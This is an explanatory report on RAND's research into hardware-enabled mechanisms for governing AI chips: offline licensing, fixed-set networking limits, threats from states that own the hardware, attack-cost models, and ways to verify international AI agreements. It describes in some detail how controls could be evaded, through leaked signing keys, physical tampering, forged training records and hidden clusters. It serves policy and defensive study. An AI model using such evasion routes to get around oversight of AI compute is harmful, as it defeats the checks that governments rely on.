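# RAND research on hardware-enabled governance of AI chips and its robustness against states

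## The 2024 proposal to build export rules into AI chips

A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a security feature in an AI chip or related hardware that enforces a rule on the chip's use or helps to check compliance with it. For example, a chip might stop working if its owner fails to renew a permit, or it might exchange data at full speed only with chips on a fixed list. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, has studied HEMs since January 2024. Its researchers first asked whether HEMs could help to enforce US export controls on AI chips, and later whether rival governments could use them to verify an agreement on AI. Verification is harder because the government under inspection possesses the chips and can use a state's resources to defeat their security features.

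A data-centre AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models need many of these chips because models have improved as more computation has gone into training them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, report that the computation in the largest training runs had grown more than fourfold a year for a decade, and give more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as an example of what a frontier developer uses. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak rate of an H100, one chip would take about 3,200 years to reach that figure, while 100,000 chips working together without loss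 would take less than twelve days. The chips must constantly exchange intermediate results, so a training cluster also depends on fast links between them.

This dependence on equipment attracts regulators. Anyone can copy data and algorithms across a border, but only a handful of companies make the chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule aimed at them would leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

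### What the export controls cover

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the US Commerce Department, created two classification numbers. 3A090 covers specified high-performance chips and 4A090 covers computers and other equipment containing them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. The bureau revised the controls a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives their purpose as limiting the development of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. Exporters must apply for a licence to ship the chips to a long list of countries. Officials start from a presumption of denial for China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and for companies headquartered there, and from a presumption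 of approval for the other destinations on the list.

The 2023 rule measures a chip by its "total processing performance", which is its rate of operations multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the revision exempted some high-end gaming chips. The revision also aimed to stop buyers from combining many smaller data-centre chips to match one restricted chip.

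An export licence is a decision about a transaction, based on what the exporter knows about the buyer and the buyer's plans. It does not control what happens to the chip after delivery. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR*, submitted on 17 January 2024, describes an exporter who ships chips to a manufacturer. The manufacturer builds servers and sells them to distributors, who sell them to their own customers. The association asked what the bureau expected of an exporter who did not know the ultimate end use. O'Gara and colleagues point to evidence of large-scale diversion of AI chips to controlled countries.

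### The RAND working paper and its aim

The day after the industry group filed its comments, Gabriel Kulp and six RAND colleagues (Daniel Gonzales, Everett Smith, Lennart Heim, Prateek Puri, Michael Vermeer and Zev Winkelman) published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, an 81-page working paper. The aim stated in its subtitle is to develop technical solutions that would exempt items from classifications 3A090 and 4A090. RAND's abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, describes two mechanisms that could limit the uses of US-designed high-performance chips and an analysis of the threats to those mechanisms. Petrie (2024) notes in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* that the bureau had asked for proposals for technical mechanisms to support its controls.

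Manufacturers might be able to sell more chips to China if hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) prevented buyers from misusing them. China accounted for 35 per cent of US chip sales in 2022, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. O'Gara and colleagues see the same incentive but doubt that HEMs would lead governments to roll back existing controls. Governments might first need extremely high confidence in a HEM, and would probably still want other layers of defence. O'Gara and colleagues think it more likely that HEMs would help to limit new controls. If HEMs could reveal smuggling through third countries, the US government would have less reason to extend its controls to those countries.

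A HEM must therefore meet a demanding standard if it is to justify exempting chips from an export ban. If a government adds a HEM to chips that remain banned for sale to an adversary, the ban still applies when the HEM fails. But if the government has lifted the ban because of the HEM, the adversary gets the chips.

Both of RAND's designs use a few standard security techniques. A digital signature is a number that the holder of a secret "private key" computes from a message; anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. Secure boot uses signatures and is meant to let a chip start only with approved system software. Manufacturers usually add a counter that only increases, so that an owner cannot go back to an older approved version with a known flaw. Confidential Computing is a set of hardware features that run an agreed program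 on encrypted data and sign the result without exposing the data. An outsider could use it to learn that a particular test had run on a model without seeing the model.

Tamper-evident hardware shows signs of interference, so it helps only if someone inspects it. Attempts to interfere with tamper-proof hardware either fail or disable the device. O'Gara and colleagues use "tamper-proof" only for protection that holds against the skills and budget of every relevant attacker. A casing could therefore qualify when the relevant attackers are smugglers but not when they include a government.

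### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip works fully only while it holds a valid, digitally signed licence that its owner must renew. This licence is a computer file, separate from the paper export licence, although the same authority might issue both. Kulp and his co-authors divided the mechanism into the licence, a meter that measures use, and a "throttling action" that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had already proposed renewable operating licences for data-centre AI chips ten days before RAND's paper appeared, and noted that some commercial hardware used them (CNAS 2024).

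Petrie turned the general idea into a detailed design, which works as follows:

1. A regulator writes a small file that names one chip, grants it a number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor's work) and carries a serial number. The regulator signs the file with its private key.
2. The owner loads the file onto the chip. The chip needs no internet connection for this, so the method also suits data centres that keep their machines offline for security.
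3. After secure boot, the chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, compares the name in the file with its own identity, and confirms that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
4. If the file passes, the chip records the serial number, adds the allowance to its meter and runs normally.
5. The meter counts down. At zero the chip halts and looks for another valid licence. Without one it does no further work.

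The signature check stops an owner from forging licences, the chip identity check stops one licence from being used for thousands of chips, and the serial number check stops an owner from using the same licence twice.

Kulp and his co-authors listed several quantities that could be metered, including elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations and transfers to memory. Counting the data that passes between chips, for instance, gives some information about distributed training, while counting clock cycles shows only how hard the chip has worked. Petrie still prefers clock cycles, because every AI chip can already count them and his design only needs to switch a chip on or off. His sample licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in under eight days.

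As a hypothetical example, suppose that a licence lets each chip run for 720 hours, and that smugglers divert 10,000 continuously running chips after 10 days. If the lock holds, the new holders get the remaining 480 hours from each chip, or 4.8 million chip-hours in total. At a constant 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, that is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, or a sixth of the amount that once triggered a report to the US government.

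The example assumes that the meter keeps its reading while the chips travel without power. In Petrie's design, the rest of a partly used licence is lost when the chip powers off, so the smuggled chips would not work without spare licences. One unused licence per chip would give the smugglers 7.2 million chip-hours, more than the chips had left before they were powered off. To counter such stockpiling, Petrie would require owners to prove, with a signed report from the chip, that they have used their old licences before they receive new ones.

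Shorter licences would also limit the loss. With 72-hour licences, the same 10,000 chips could never have more than 720,000 chip-hours left on the licences in use. But the owner would have to renew ten times as often as with 720-hour licences, and the chip would have to keep a secure record of ten times as many licences. Petrie suggests keeping that record in fuses that can't be restored once burned, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them free. If each licence burned one fuse, 100 fuses would last more than eight years with 720-hour licences and 300 days with 72-hour licences. He also describes a way around this limit, in which the chip sends the regulator a new request each time it starts, though this makes the system more complicated.

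Offline licensing addresses theft and smuggling, and it lets a regulator withdraw approval from an owner by withholding the next licence. It does not detect misuse by owners in good standing. Petrie's meter does not distinguish between kinds of work, so an approved owner could train a prohibited model, or rent the chips to a customer who could not lawfully buy them, and the meter would count down as usual. The licence also does not show where a chip is. A front company could keep filing false applications for smuggled chips until an inspector came to count them, so each renewal has some of the same weakness as paper controls.

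### The fixed set

The second design in the working paper, called a fixed set, restricts which other chips a chip can be networked with, and how many, so that a buyer cannot assemble a large cluster from many small purchases. The 2023 export rule tries to prevent this by scoring individual chips, whereas a fixed set would limit the connections between them.

O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp writing in a personal capacity, describe how it would work. The manufacturer groups chips into a pod and authorises each chip to connect only with the others in that pod. A protected component, the "root of trust", confirms the members' identities. Data moves at full speed inside the pod, but traffic to the outside passes through a deliberately narrow channel. The chips check for unauthorised changes, such as altered system software or an additional member, and shut down if they find any. The owner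 can still run models and train small ones, but joining many pods into a frontier training cluster should be too slow to be worthwhile.

Whether the link is too slow depends on how often the pods need to exchange data. In a hypothetical example, two pods train copies of a model with a trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and exchange two bytes per parameter over a link of 10 gigabits a second. Each exchange takes about 27 minutes. If the training method requires an exchange after every ten-second step, the pods are idle nearly all the time. The delay adds only about a third to the total time if the method allows 500 steps between exchanges.

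Researchers have been reducing how much chips need to communicate during training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites work that reached comparable model performance with less bandwidth than training previously required, and concludes that the fixed set may quickly lose its effectiveness. This seems to be the most serious weakness in the design, because an attacker could link pods into a cluster without breaking their protections. O'Gara and colleagues expect this trend to weaken licensing much less, because a licensed chip uses up its allowance wherever it is.

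An attacker could also get around the restriction by compromising a few devices and using them to carry training updates between pods, which would take far less effort than breaking every chip. Data might instead travel through the ordinary processor in each server, with some loss of speed. The restriction does not cover work that fits inside one pod, so a military user with a single pod could run a trained model for surveillance or weapons design, which are among the uses the export rule is meant to prevent.

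The fixed set is also hard to maintain, because chips in large clusters break down and have to be replaced. O'Gara and colleagues discuss an adjustable cap as an alternative. Chips would check each other's cryptographic identities, and a regulator could raise or lower the number allowed to connect. This would make repairs easier, but it would also give attackers a new target, the instruction that raises the cap.

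Progress from proposal to product has been slow. Petrie thought in 2024 that manufacturers might deliver a licensing system as a software update within a year, and a sturdier hardware version in two to four years. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) cites a review that found that enforcement mechanisms were largely policy proposals, without circuit designs that a manufacturer could build. Meanwhile, the stock of chips without any such mechanism keeps growing.

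### The April 2024 workshop

In April 2024, three months after the working paper, RAND brought together thirteen outside experts, who considered four HEM options in three activities. RAND had held interviews beforehand, and it published its account in June 2025. The interviewees did not speak for RAND. A group of this size can show where specialists expect problems, but it cannot establish that a given chip would withstand an attack.

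One view in the account is that no single solution is enough. The working paper's designs support this, because a licence limits how long a chip runs and a fixed set limits how many chips run together, but neither identifies a prohibited model. Another view is that simpler designs may be more secure. O'Gara and colleagues, who drew on a separate workshop in August 2024, reason similarly when they suggest confining the monitoring to a few well-protected components, so that engineers have less to defend. Simplicity conflicts with coverage, because each additional kind of misuse that a HEM is meant to catch requires another meter, check or channel to the regulator.

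The account also describes broad designs as more prone to misuse. If a mechanism lets a government see or stop a wide range of computing, an official can abuse that power, and an intruder who steals the keys gains it too. One precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s and which was built to let government agencies listen to calls. O'Gara and colleagues write that worries about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide adoption.

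Finally, some proposals would have governments make HEMs a condition of sale. In December 2024, CNAS (2024) proposed that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and exempt hardware that has them from new export restrictions. The Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill described in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, would instead require security mechanisms on every 3A090 and 4A090 chip before export.

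## How well chips resist tampering by a state

A licence or a fixed set restrains a chip's owner only while the owner cannot disable it. Kulp and his co-authors therefore analysed threats, attack vectors and protections in their 2024 working paper. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they noted that a licence's meter could build on counters already in Nvidia's H100. But these counters are meant for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, the chip's lowest-level code. O'Gara and colleagues add that users can reset such counters, so a licence would need a more secure meter.

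Attacks on a HEM fall into four broad classes. The table pairs them with defences that appear in Petrie's licensing design, his later *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), the work of O'Gara and colleagues, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025).

| Class of attack | What the attacker gains | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Control of the code that checks licences or reads the meter | Small and heavily tested code, signed updates |
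| Leaked signing keys | Licences or software that chips accept as genuine | Approval by several key holders, cancellation of stolen keys |
| Physical interference | A chip's stored secrets, or a chip whose lock no longer works | Enclosures that detect intrusion and erase keys, locks spread across the chip |
| Compromised design or manufacture | A hidden weakness in many chips at once | Trusted suppliers, open designs, oversight of factories, scans of sampled chips |

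A leaked key could be especially damaging, because an attacker could use it to issue licences without breaking the chips' defences. Petrie suggests that a chip should require signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds. With three regulators and a two-thirds rule, a thief would need two keys, and no single regulator could block a licence that the other two supported.

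### The owner as the attacker

Ordinary computer security protects owners against outsiders and relies on them to lock the server room, install updates and investigate break-ins. With a HEM, the owner may be the attacker and may do none of this. In an April critique of the RAND and CNAS proposals, Rohlf (2024) expects updates to be harder to deliver than for ordinary software because the adversary holds the device. A regulator could make the next licence conditional on an update, but that only works on chips whose lock is still intact.

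Enclosures, secure boot and encryption offer HEMs limited protection against adversaries who possess the hardware and can study and alter it for as long as they like, according to the abstract of a talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference. A state can also buy many chips and ruin some of them while learning how to attack them. Rohlf considers physical attacks "usually not insurmountable" for a state with a large supply of devices, and expects states to try to steal the source code as well.

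Some vendors already advertise protection against people with physical access to the machine. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) describes physical attacks that weaken the protected execution areas in Nvidia, AMD and Intel products. It also criticises more than a dozen organisations for giving confusing, misleading or false assurances about these areas.

### What an attack would cost

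Suppose an attacker spends a fixed sum F to find a way around a HEM, then another c on each chip. Defeating the HEM on n chips costs F + nc, or F/n + c per chip. The following figures are illustrative because nobody has published reliable prices for such an attack.

Suppose a state spends $20 million developing an attack and uses it on 10,000 chips. If the attack exploits a flaw that works on every chip with no further effort, it costs $2,000 a chip. If each chip also needs $10,000 of physical work, it costs $12,000 a chip. Both are well below a chip price of $30,000. At 100,000 chips, the first attack costs only $200 a chip, while the second still costs $10,200.

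For this reason, Rohlf argues that the cost of an attack must grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. A software flaw shared by every HEM would be cheap to exploit, while extracting a different secret key from each chip with custom equipment could cost much more. In the model, removing flaws raises F, but a high F gives little protection against a buyer of very many chips. Raising F tenfold to $200 million adds $18,000 per chip for a buyer of 10,000 chips, but only $180 per chip for a buyer of a million.

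A state under an export ban may pay more to unlock a chip than the chip's price, because it can't simply buy an unrestricted one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* assumes a secret non-state project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, which allows up to $100,000 a chip. With a fixed cost F of $20 million, the cost per chip c would have to reach $98,000 before unlocking 10,000 chips used up the budget, and a state could spend more.

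A defence that destroys chips under attack also raises the attacker's costs. If half the chips fail during the physical work, the attacker must start with 20,000 to end up with 10,000. The attack then costs $220 million, and the 10,000 ruined chips add a loss of $300 million. Each working chip therefore costs $52,000 to unlock, compared with $12,000 if none fail.

Petrie's embedded off-switches are meant to raise c. His design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks the licence and controls some essential circuitry, so a physical attacker would have to make thousands of precise alterations to every chip. Ansari reports that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use less than 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent. But the blocks have no single protective boundary, and if they share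 a design flaw, the attacker may be able to defeat them together, which would bring c back towards zero.

### The August 2024 workshop

O'Gara and colleagues based their paper on an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Kulp wrote in his own name, so the paper does not give RAND's position. They take three adversary settings from CNAS. Attackers in the minimally adversarial setting spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. Those in the covertly adversarial setting will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. Those in the openly adversarial setting will spend very large sums and do not care whether they are discovered.

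Tamper-evident hardware can deter a state that has joined an agreement and wants to cheat in secret, if inspectors regularly examine the chips. It does little against a state that has obtained smuggled chips, because no inspector will see them. The original aim of exempting chips from export controls is closer to the second case, so it requires a defence that prevents tampering or disables the chip.

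O'Gara and colleagues discuss several ways to build an enclosure that responds to tampering. It could contain a mesh that senses intrusion, or a radio that detects changes in how waves reflect inside it. On detecting a breach, the device could erase the keys it needs to start, blow internal fuses or physically destroy the chip. These sensors need power, so a battery might have to keep them running during shipping and storage. Alternatively, the chip's encryption key could be derived from measurements of tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Damaging the enclosure would change those measurements, so the key could no longer be derived, even if the power was off when the damage occurred.

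They also suggest using several chip designs, so that one successful attack does not compromise every chip. If five designs each accounted for a fifth of the chips, an attacker who wanted to compromise them all might have to pay F five times. Regularly replacing old models could also make attackers start again, though this would be less effective against a state content to keep using old chips.

It is unclear how well any of these protections would work on an AI chip. Much of the research on physical security concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and its enclosure must let the heat out. Researchers may also need the chip designers' cooperation to test protections on real products. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using reprogrammable chips instead for early experiments.

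False alarms are another open problem. If a data centre had 100,000 enclosures and each wrongly detected an intrusion once every ten years on average, the operator would face about 27 false alarms a day. If each one destroyed a $30,000 chip, the losses would come to $300 million a year. A milder response would cost less but might leave an attacker with a working chip.

It is unclear whether protecting chips from tampering will become easier over time. The equipment for imaging and altering chips is getting cheaper. Smaller circuits and additional layers make it harder for an attacker to find the security features, but also harder for an inspector to find anything an attacker has hidden.

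### RAND's 2025 verdict

Baker and colleagues examined the problem with an international agreement in mind, reviewing the literature and interviewing 18 experts in fields including computer security, hardware, machine learning and international relations. They think security features built into AI chips have a large advantage because they can observe the code and data directly, while outside devices must infer what a chip is doing. Their method would also depend on secure boot that is at least tamper-evident. But they found six challenges to confidence in the chips' security.

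Their first concern is that hardware security features have a mixed track record. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated those of leading companies. In 2020, for instance, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high-level certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's Confidential Computing and related technologies. The count excludes Nvidia and does not show how many of the flaws would defeat a HEM. Some products have improved. Publicly known methods for bypassing secure boot on iPhones, for example, now work only on phones that have gone several years without an update. Rohlf doubts that the iPhone comparison is reassuring, because a state would invest far more in defeating an export control than anyone invests in unlocking a phone.

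The second challenge is poor security practice. Hardware researchers told Baker and colleagues that companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products. Nvidia said it had no programme to reward people who report flaws, and companies with one rarely offer more than $100,000. Several interviewees favoured a part of the chip dedicated to security, which leading AI chips lacked. Nvidia's chips instead have a processor that also handles other tasks.

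Commercial pressure also discourages security, because protections can slow a chip down and fixing a flaw can delay its release. One interviewee said it was "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security.

The relationship between the governments creates two more challenges. Each government may distrust the companies that design and make the other's chips, and this is especially likely between the United States and China. The inspected government may also control the buildings and networks in which the chips operate. Baker and colleagues suggest that physical monitoring and secure design could counter some of the attacks this control makes possible.

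The last challenge is that engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, although they can correct some flaws in firmware. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. That covers only the purchase price, not installation or lost computing time. They cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023 alone.

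RAND researchers conclude that, without a major effort that might include replacing millions of chips, built-in mechanisms will probably have irreparable flaws that let a state circumvent them. The risk is greatest for mechanisms that are complex or change over time. The researchers concede that existing features may prove secure enough. Their evidence comes mostly from the history of related products and from expert judgement, since there was no finished mechanism for a state-level team to attack. This evidence is better support for low confidence in the present chips than for any particular probability of failure. A government deciding whether to rely on those chips may find low confidence reason enough to look for other checks.

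### Remedies for the chip

A dedicated security module would keep keys and signature checks away from the chip's main processor, and its small size would make it easier to test. O'Gara and colleagues warn that it would still depend on accurate inputs, because it would put a valid signature on a false reading from an altered meter. Its simplicity does not guarantee security either; one of Baker's interviewees said that security researchers had broken every such module they had obtained.

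Open designs would let both governments, as well as independent researchers, look for flaws before the chips are made. One interviewee described a laboratory that did about 90 per cent of its attack testing on open-source hardware because it was easier to study and its makers were more willing to respond. Closed designs, such as Nvidia's Confidential Computing, are harder to examine. Researchers studying that system for *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together their account from scattered and incomplete information, and could inspect the source code of only one component. They found security weaknesses and reported them to Nvidia. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 study of the same system, adds that Nvidia's efforts to remain compatible with older components made its security harder to assess.

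A sound open design helps only if the factory builds it. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors take a random sample of chips, remove their layers, scan the circuits and compare them with the published design. If 1 per cent of chips contained an alteration and every scan were accurate, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. If only 0.1 per cent were altered, inspectors would need about 3,000 chips for the same chance. Taking a chip apart destroys it, so at $30,000 each the samples would cost $9 million and $90 million. Accuracy is the harder problem, and they list matching a scanned layout to its design files as an unsolved research task.

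Formal verification uses a mathematical proof that a computer can check to show that a design has a stated property. For a licensing module, the property might be that no sequence of inputs can increase the allowance without a valid signature. In 2025, Baker and colleagues described such proofs as laborious and hard to apply to complex systems, but thought AI might reduce the effort.

If proofs were easier to produce, it would be more realistic to verify the firmware of a small security module, and perhaps its circuits. The proofs would mainly address software flaws and design mistakes, and could not stop someone from altering the finished chip. Choosing which properties to prove is also a substantial task, since *Hardware Security Failure Scenarios* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, describes 98 ways hardware weaknesses can lead to security failures.

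Ansari argues for a lower standard than absolute tamper-proofing: tamper evidence like that used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states have not diverted nuclear material. Under this standard, a chip could fail to withstand some attacks by a state as long as it made them hard to conceal. Ansari also rates 20 governance mechanisms on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative, and places on-chip metering in the second-lowest category, "requires R&D".

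Detecting tampering is a more attainable goal than preventing it, and it fits an agreement under which inspectors have access to the chips. It would not be enough for the 2024 proposal to exempt chips from export bans, because the evidence might come only after the buyer had used the chips, or never. Even this lower standard would take about five and a half to eight years to reach, based on a CNAS estimate, cited by Ansari, of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread deployment.

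RAND's more recent work on data centres assumes a different relationship between owner and attacker. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, proposes facilities that run trained models and protect them from the most advanced state attackers. The design divides the system into isolated parts, uses one-way data links, and applies formal methods to the most critical components. The researchers say that operators could build such facilities today with proven technology, but that fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. According to MATS, a research training programme, Kulp now runs ISL, a non-profit outside RAND that develops security for the most sensitive AI data centres.

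The report is evidence that strong protection against a state may be feasible when the owner wants it and will accept the restrictions. A government trying to defeat a HEM in its own data centre would control the building, the staff and the network connections. The approach could be more useful for a small, separate facility that both governments help guard.

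## Checking what known data centres are doing

Because AI chips may have flaws that a state can exploit, Baker and colleagues also looked for checks that work outside the chips. In their July 2025 report, they examine how governments could verify compliance with rules on the models, data and code used in large-scale AI without exposing their secrets to each other. For instance, a rule might require developers to test, before deploying a model widely, whether it would help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

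The researchers started from an International Atomic Energy Agency framework for checking whether a state's declarations are correct and complete. They collected possible mechanisms from the literature, looked for ways to defeat each one, and revised it until further progress would have needed a separate research project. In 18 interviews, they asked specialists to point out errors and omissions or to answer narrower technical questions. The report's main mechanisms are those for which they could outline a plausible defence against every attack they had identified, which is a weaker test than surviving attacks by an outside team.

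They use "large-scale" to mean the amount of computation that thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. A much lower threshold would also cover ordinary computing. They calculate that 100 high-end gaming processors match 33 H100s, so a rule covering tens of AI chips would also require checks on gamers' hardware. They concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when someone uses it on a smaller scale.

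The most demanding assumption Baker and colleagues make is that a government may coordinate chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users to deceive the other side. Many ordinary methods depend on at least one of these groups being honest. For example, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits in which a cloud company works out each customer's total computation from its allocation logs and billing records. A company colluding with its government could supply false records. Several security experts told Baker and colleagues that their own work usually deals with different threats.

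### Four claims to verify

The party that must show it complies is called the Prover, and the party that checks is the Verifier. The Prover confidentially declares its large collections of AI chips and what it has used them for. The Verifier then has to establish four claims:

1. The declared work took place as described.
2. The declared work follows the rules.
3. The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
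4. The Prover has no undeclared cluster, meaning a large collection of AI chips hidden from the Verifier.

If all four claims are true, the Prover can't have broken the rules on a large scale, except by combining smaller violations of different kinds. Baker and colleagues suggest setting a lower threshold for each claim to allow for this.

A verification layer is a set of similar mechanisms that together could check all four claims without help from other layers. The report identifies six layers: security features in AI chips, network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

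A state that wants to cheat will choose the violation that the Verifier is least likely to detect. Suppose the Verifier has a 0.9 chance of detecting a violation of each of the first three claims, but only a 0.3 chance of finding an undeclared cluster. The state would build the undeclared cluster, so the whole system would have a 0.3 chance of catching it, even if one of the other figures rose to 0.99. If the Verifier adds a second, independent way of finding undeclared clusters, also with a 0.3 chance of success, the state escapes both with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and the chance of detection rises to 0.51.

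If the two checks always fail together, perhaps because both rely on the same falsified register of chips, the chance stays at 0.3. Baker and colleagues describe their layers as "largely independent", but they overlap somewhat. Network taps and analogue sensors might both send data to the same computers for analysis, and an attacker who compromised those computers would weaken both layers. Layers can also strengthen each other, because defeating a technical check takes skilled people, any of whom might reveal the plan.

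### Workload certificates

A workload certificate is a chip-signed record of which code, data and model produced a result. In the design that Baker and colleagues outline, the operator of a cluster declares at the start of each job whether the job will train or run a model, and where in memory the model and data will be. The chip's system software compares these declarations with what the job does, or signs a log for the Verifier to examine later. The software has to inspect the job itself because a Prover could disguise a prohibited model as harmless output.

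A Prover might let a chip issue an accurate certificate for a prohibited job and then delete the certificate. To reveal this, each chip could keep a count of its certificates in protected storage. If the count is 120 and the Prover presents 117, three are missing. Certificates could also record how many chip-hours each job took, so that a deletion would leave a gap in the total. Offline licensing could also be used to slow a chip down unless the Verifier confirmed receiving the latest certificates.

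A state could try to avoid certificates by adding chips that don't run the required software to the cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest having compliant chips check one another's software and record which chips took part in each job. The state might also switch off secure boot, which many products allow. An update could remove that option, but attackers have found ways around such updates before.

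A limited version of workload certificates already exists as open-source software. The researchers still list recognising models, data and code that a Prover has deliberately obscured as an unsolved problem. The certificates would also be only as reliable as the chips that sign them.

### Network taps

A network tap copies data as it passes between parts of a cluster. Taps would be most informative beside each AI chip, but the links there carry terabytes a second, often use proprietary technology, and may be inside the same package as the chip. Companies would have to redesign that hardware to add taps. Connections between servers carry roughly 100 gigabytes a second and are easier to modify, but a tap there misses whatever happens inside a server.

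Even at 100 gigabytes a second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds and collect about 8,600 terabytes a day. If 1,000 taps each kept a random ten-thousandth of their data, together they would still store about 860 terabytes a day.

The Verifier then has to work out from these samples whether the cluster ran only the declared work. The samples would include kernels, the small programs that AI chips execute. The Verifier could run some of these on trusted chips to confirm that they do what the Prover claims. It could then predict the traffic the declared code should produce and compare it with the samples, or try to reconstruct the code from the samples. Baker and colleagues say neither approach is a solved problem.

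A state could also encrypt the traffic or send data over a hidden connection. The researchers propose sharing decryption keys only with chips that the Prover oversees, and using inspections, cameras and physical barriers to find other connections. Taps that can also send data might fill most of a cluster's memory with random numbers and then request them back. A correct reply would show that the memory had little room for an undeclared model at that moment.

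*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) builds on RAND's framework but proposes placing the taps where a data centre connects to the outside world. The proposed device computes a hash of all the traffic, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data. The Prover keeps the data, and the Verifier keeps the hashes and can later demand the data behind any of them. An optical splitter lets the Prover see everything the Verifier receives. The device also rewrites message headers and adjusts timing so the Prover can't use either to smuggle out information.

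This design does not need a processor that both governments trust. It is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the data centre through the monitored cables, but it does not stop the work itself. Someone would still have to guard the building against hidden transmitters. Cankaya and colleagues provide a schematic and leave it to others to check whether the recorded traffic matches permitted work. They expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

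### Re-running part of the work

The Verifier could test the Prover's account by repeating randomly chosen parts of the declared work. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. The Verifier would take one of these copies, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result was close to the next copy. If the Prover declared that it was running a finished model, the Verifier could rerun the model on a sample of the inputs.

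A match is not conclusive, because a Prover might construct a false record that passes, for instance by joining segments from different training runs. If a record had 10,000 segments and one false join, repeating 300 segments at random would have only a 3 per cent chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend checking every segment with tests that need little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's numbers. They would also require a random starting point and a random order for the training data, which makes it harder to plan a forgery in advance. But the order can't be random if the model generates its own training data as it learns.

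The Prover could also submit dishonest code, such as a program described as training that copies a finished model out of its "training data" without training anything. The Verifier could require all training code to have a standard structure and check the main calculation with a separate program. The researchers acknowledge that these defences are rules of thumb, that there have been few experiments, and that someone may find new attacks.

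Honest work may also fail to match exactly. Computers round off fractions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and AI chips often vary the order to save time. The Prover could avoid this when running a finished model by using whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. For training, the Verifier may have to decide whether a small difference is due to rounding or cheating. In some experiments, the rounding differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

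This requires computers that can handle the Prover's secrets and that the Verifier also trusts. The report proposes "trusted clusters", small facilities with divided control. The Verifier supplies, guards and operates the machines, while the Prover supervises the operators and controls what information leaves, which might be only a "pass" or "fail". The same clusters could check the second claim, that declared work follows the rules, by running safety tests on the declared models. AI agents might eventually carry out more flexible investigations there, and the operators could erase an agent's memory afterwards, which they couldn't do with a human inspector.

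Nobody had built such a cluster for this purpose when the report appeared. Choosing its chips is also difficult, because the Prover's work is easiest to repeat on the same type of chip, which might have a hidden flaw. Simulating the chip in software would avoid this problem, but one interviewee warned that it could cost about 10,000 times as much as using the real one.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means checking that declared jobs explain all the computation known chips performed. It addresses the third claim and relies on partial re-running to confirm that the declared jobs are real. The Verifier could count active chip-hours with electricity meters and compare the total with the time the declared jobs should have taken.

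Small percentage errors matter because the totals are large. If 10,000 chips run for a 720-hour month, they provide 7.2 million chip-hours. A 10 per cent error is 720,000 chip-hours, enough to hide 1,000 chips running all month. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 10 per cent error could hide 10,000 chips, which is well within the range the agreement is supposed to cover.

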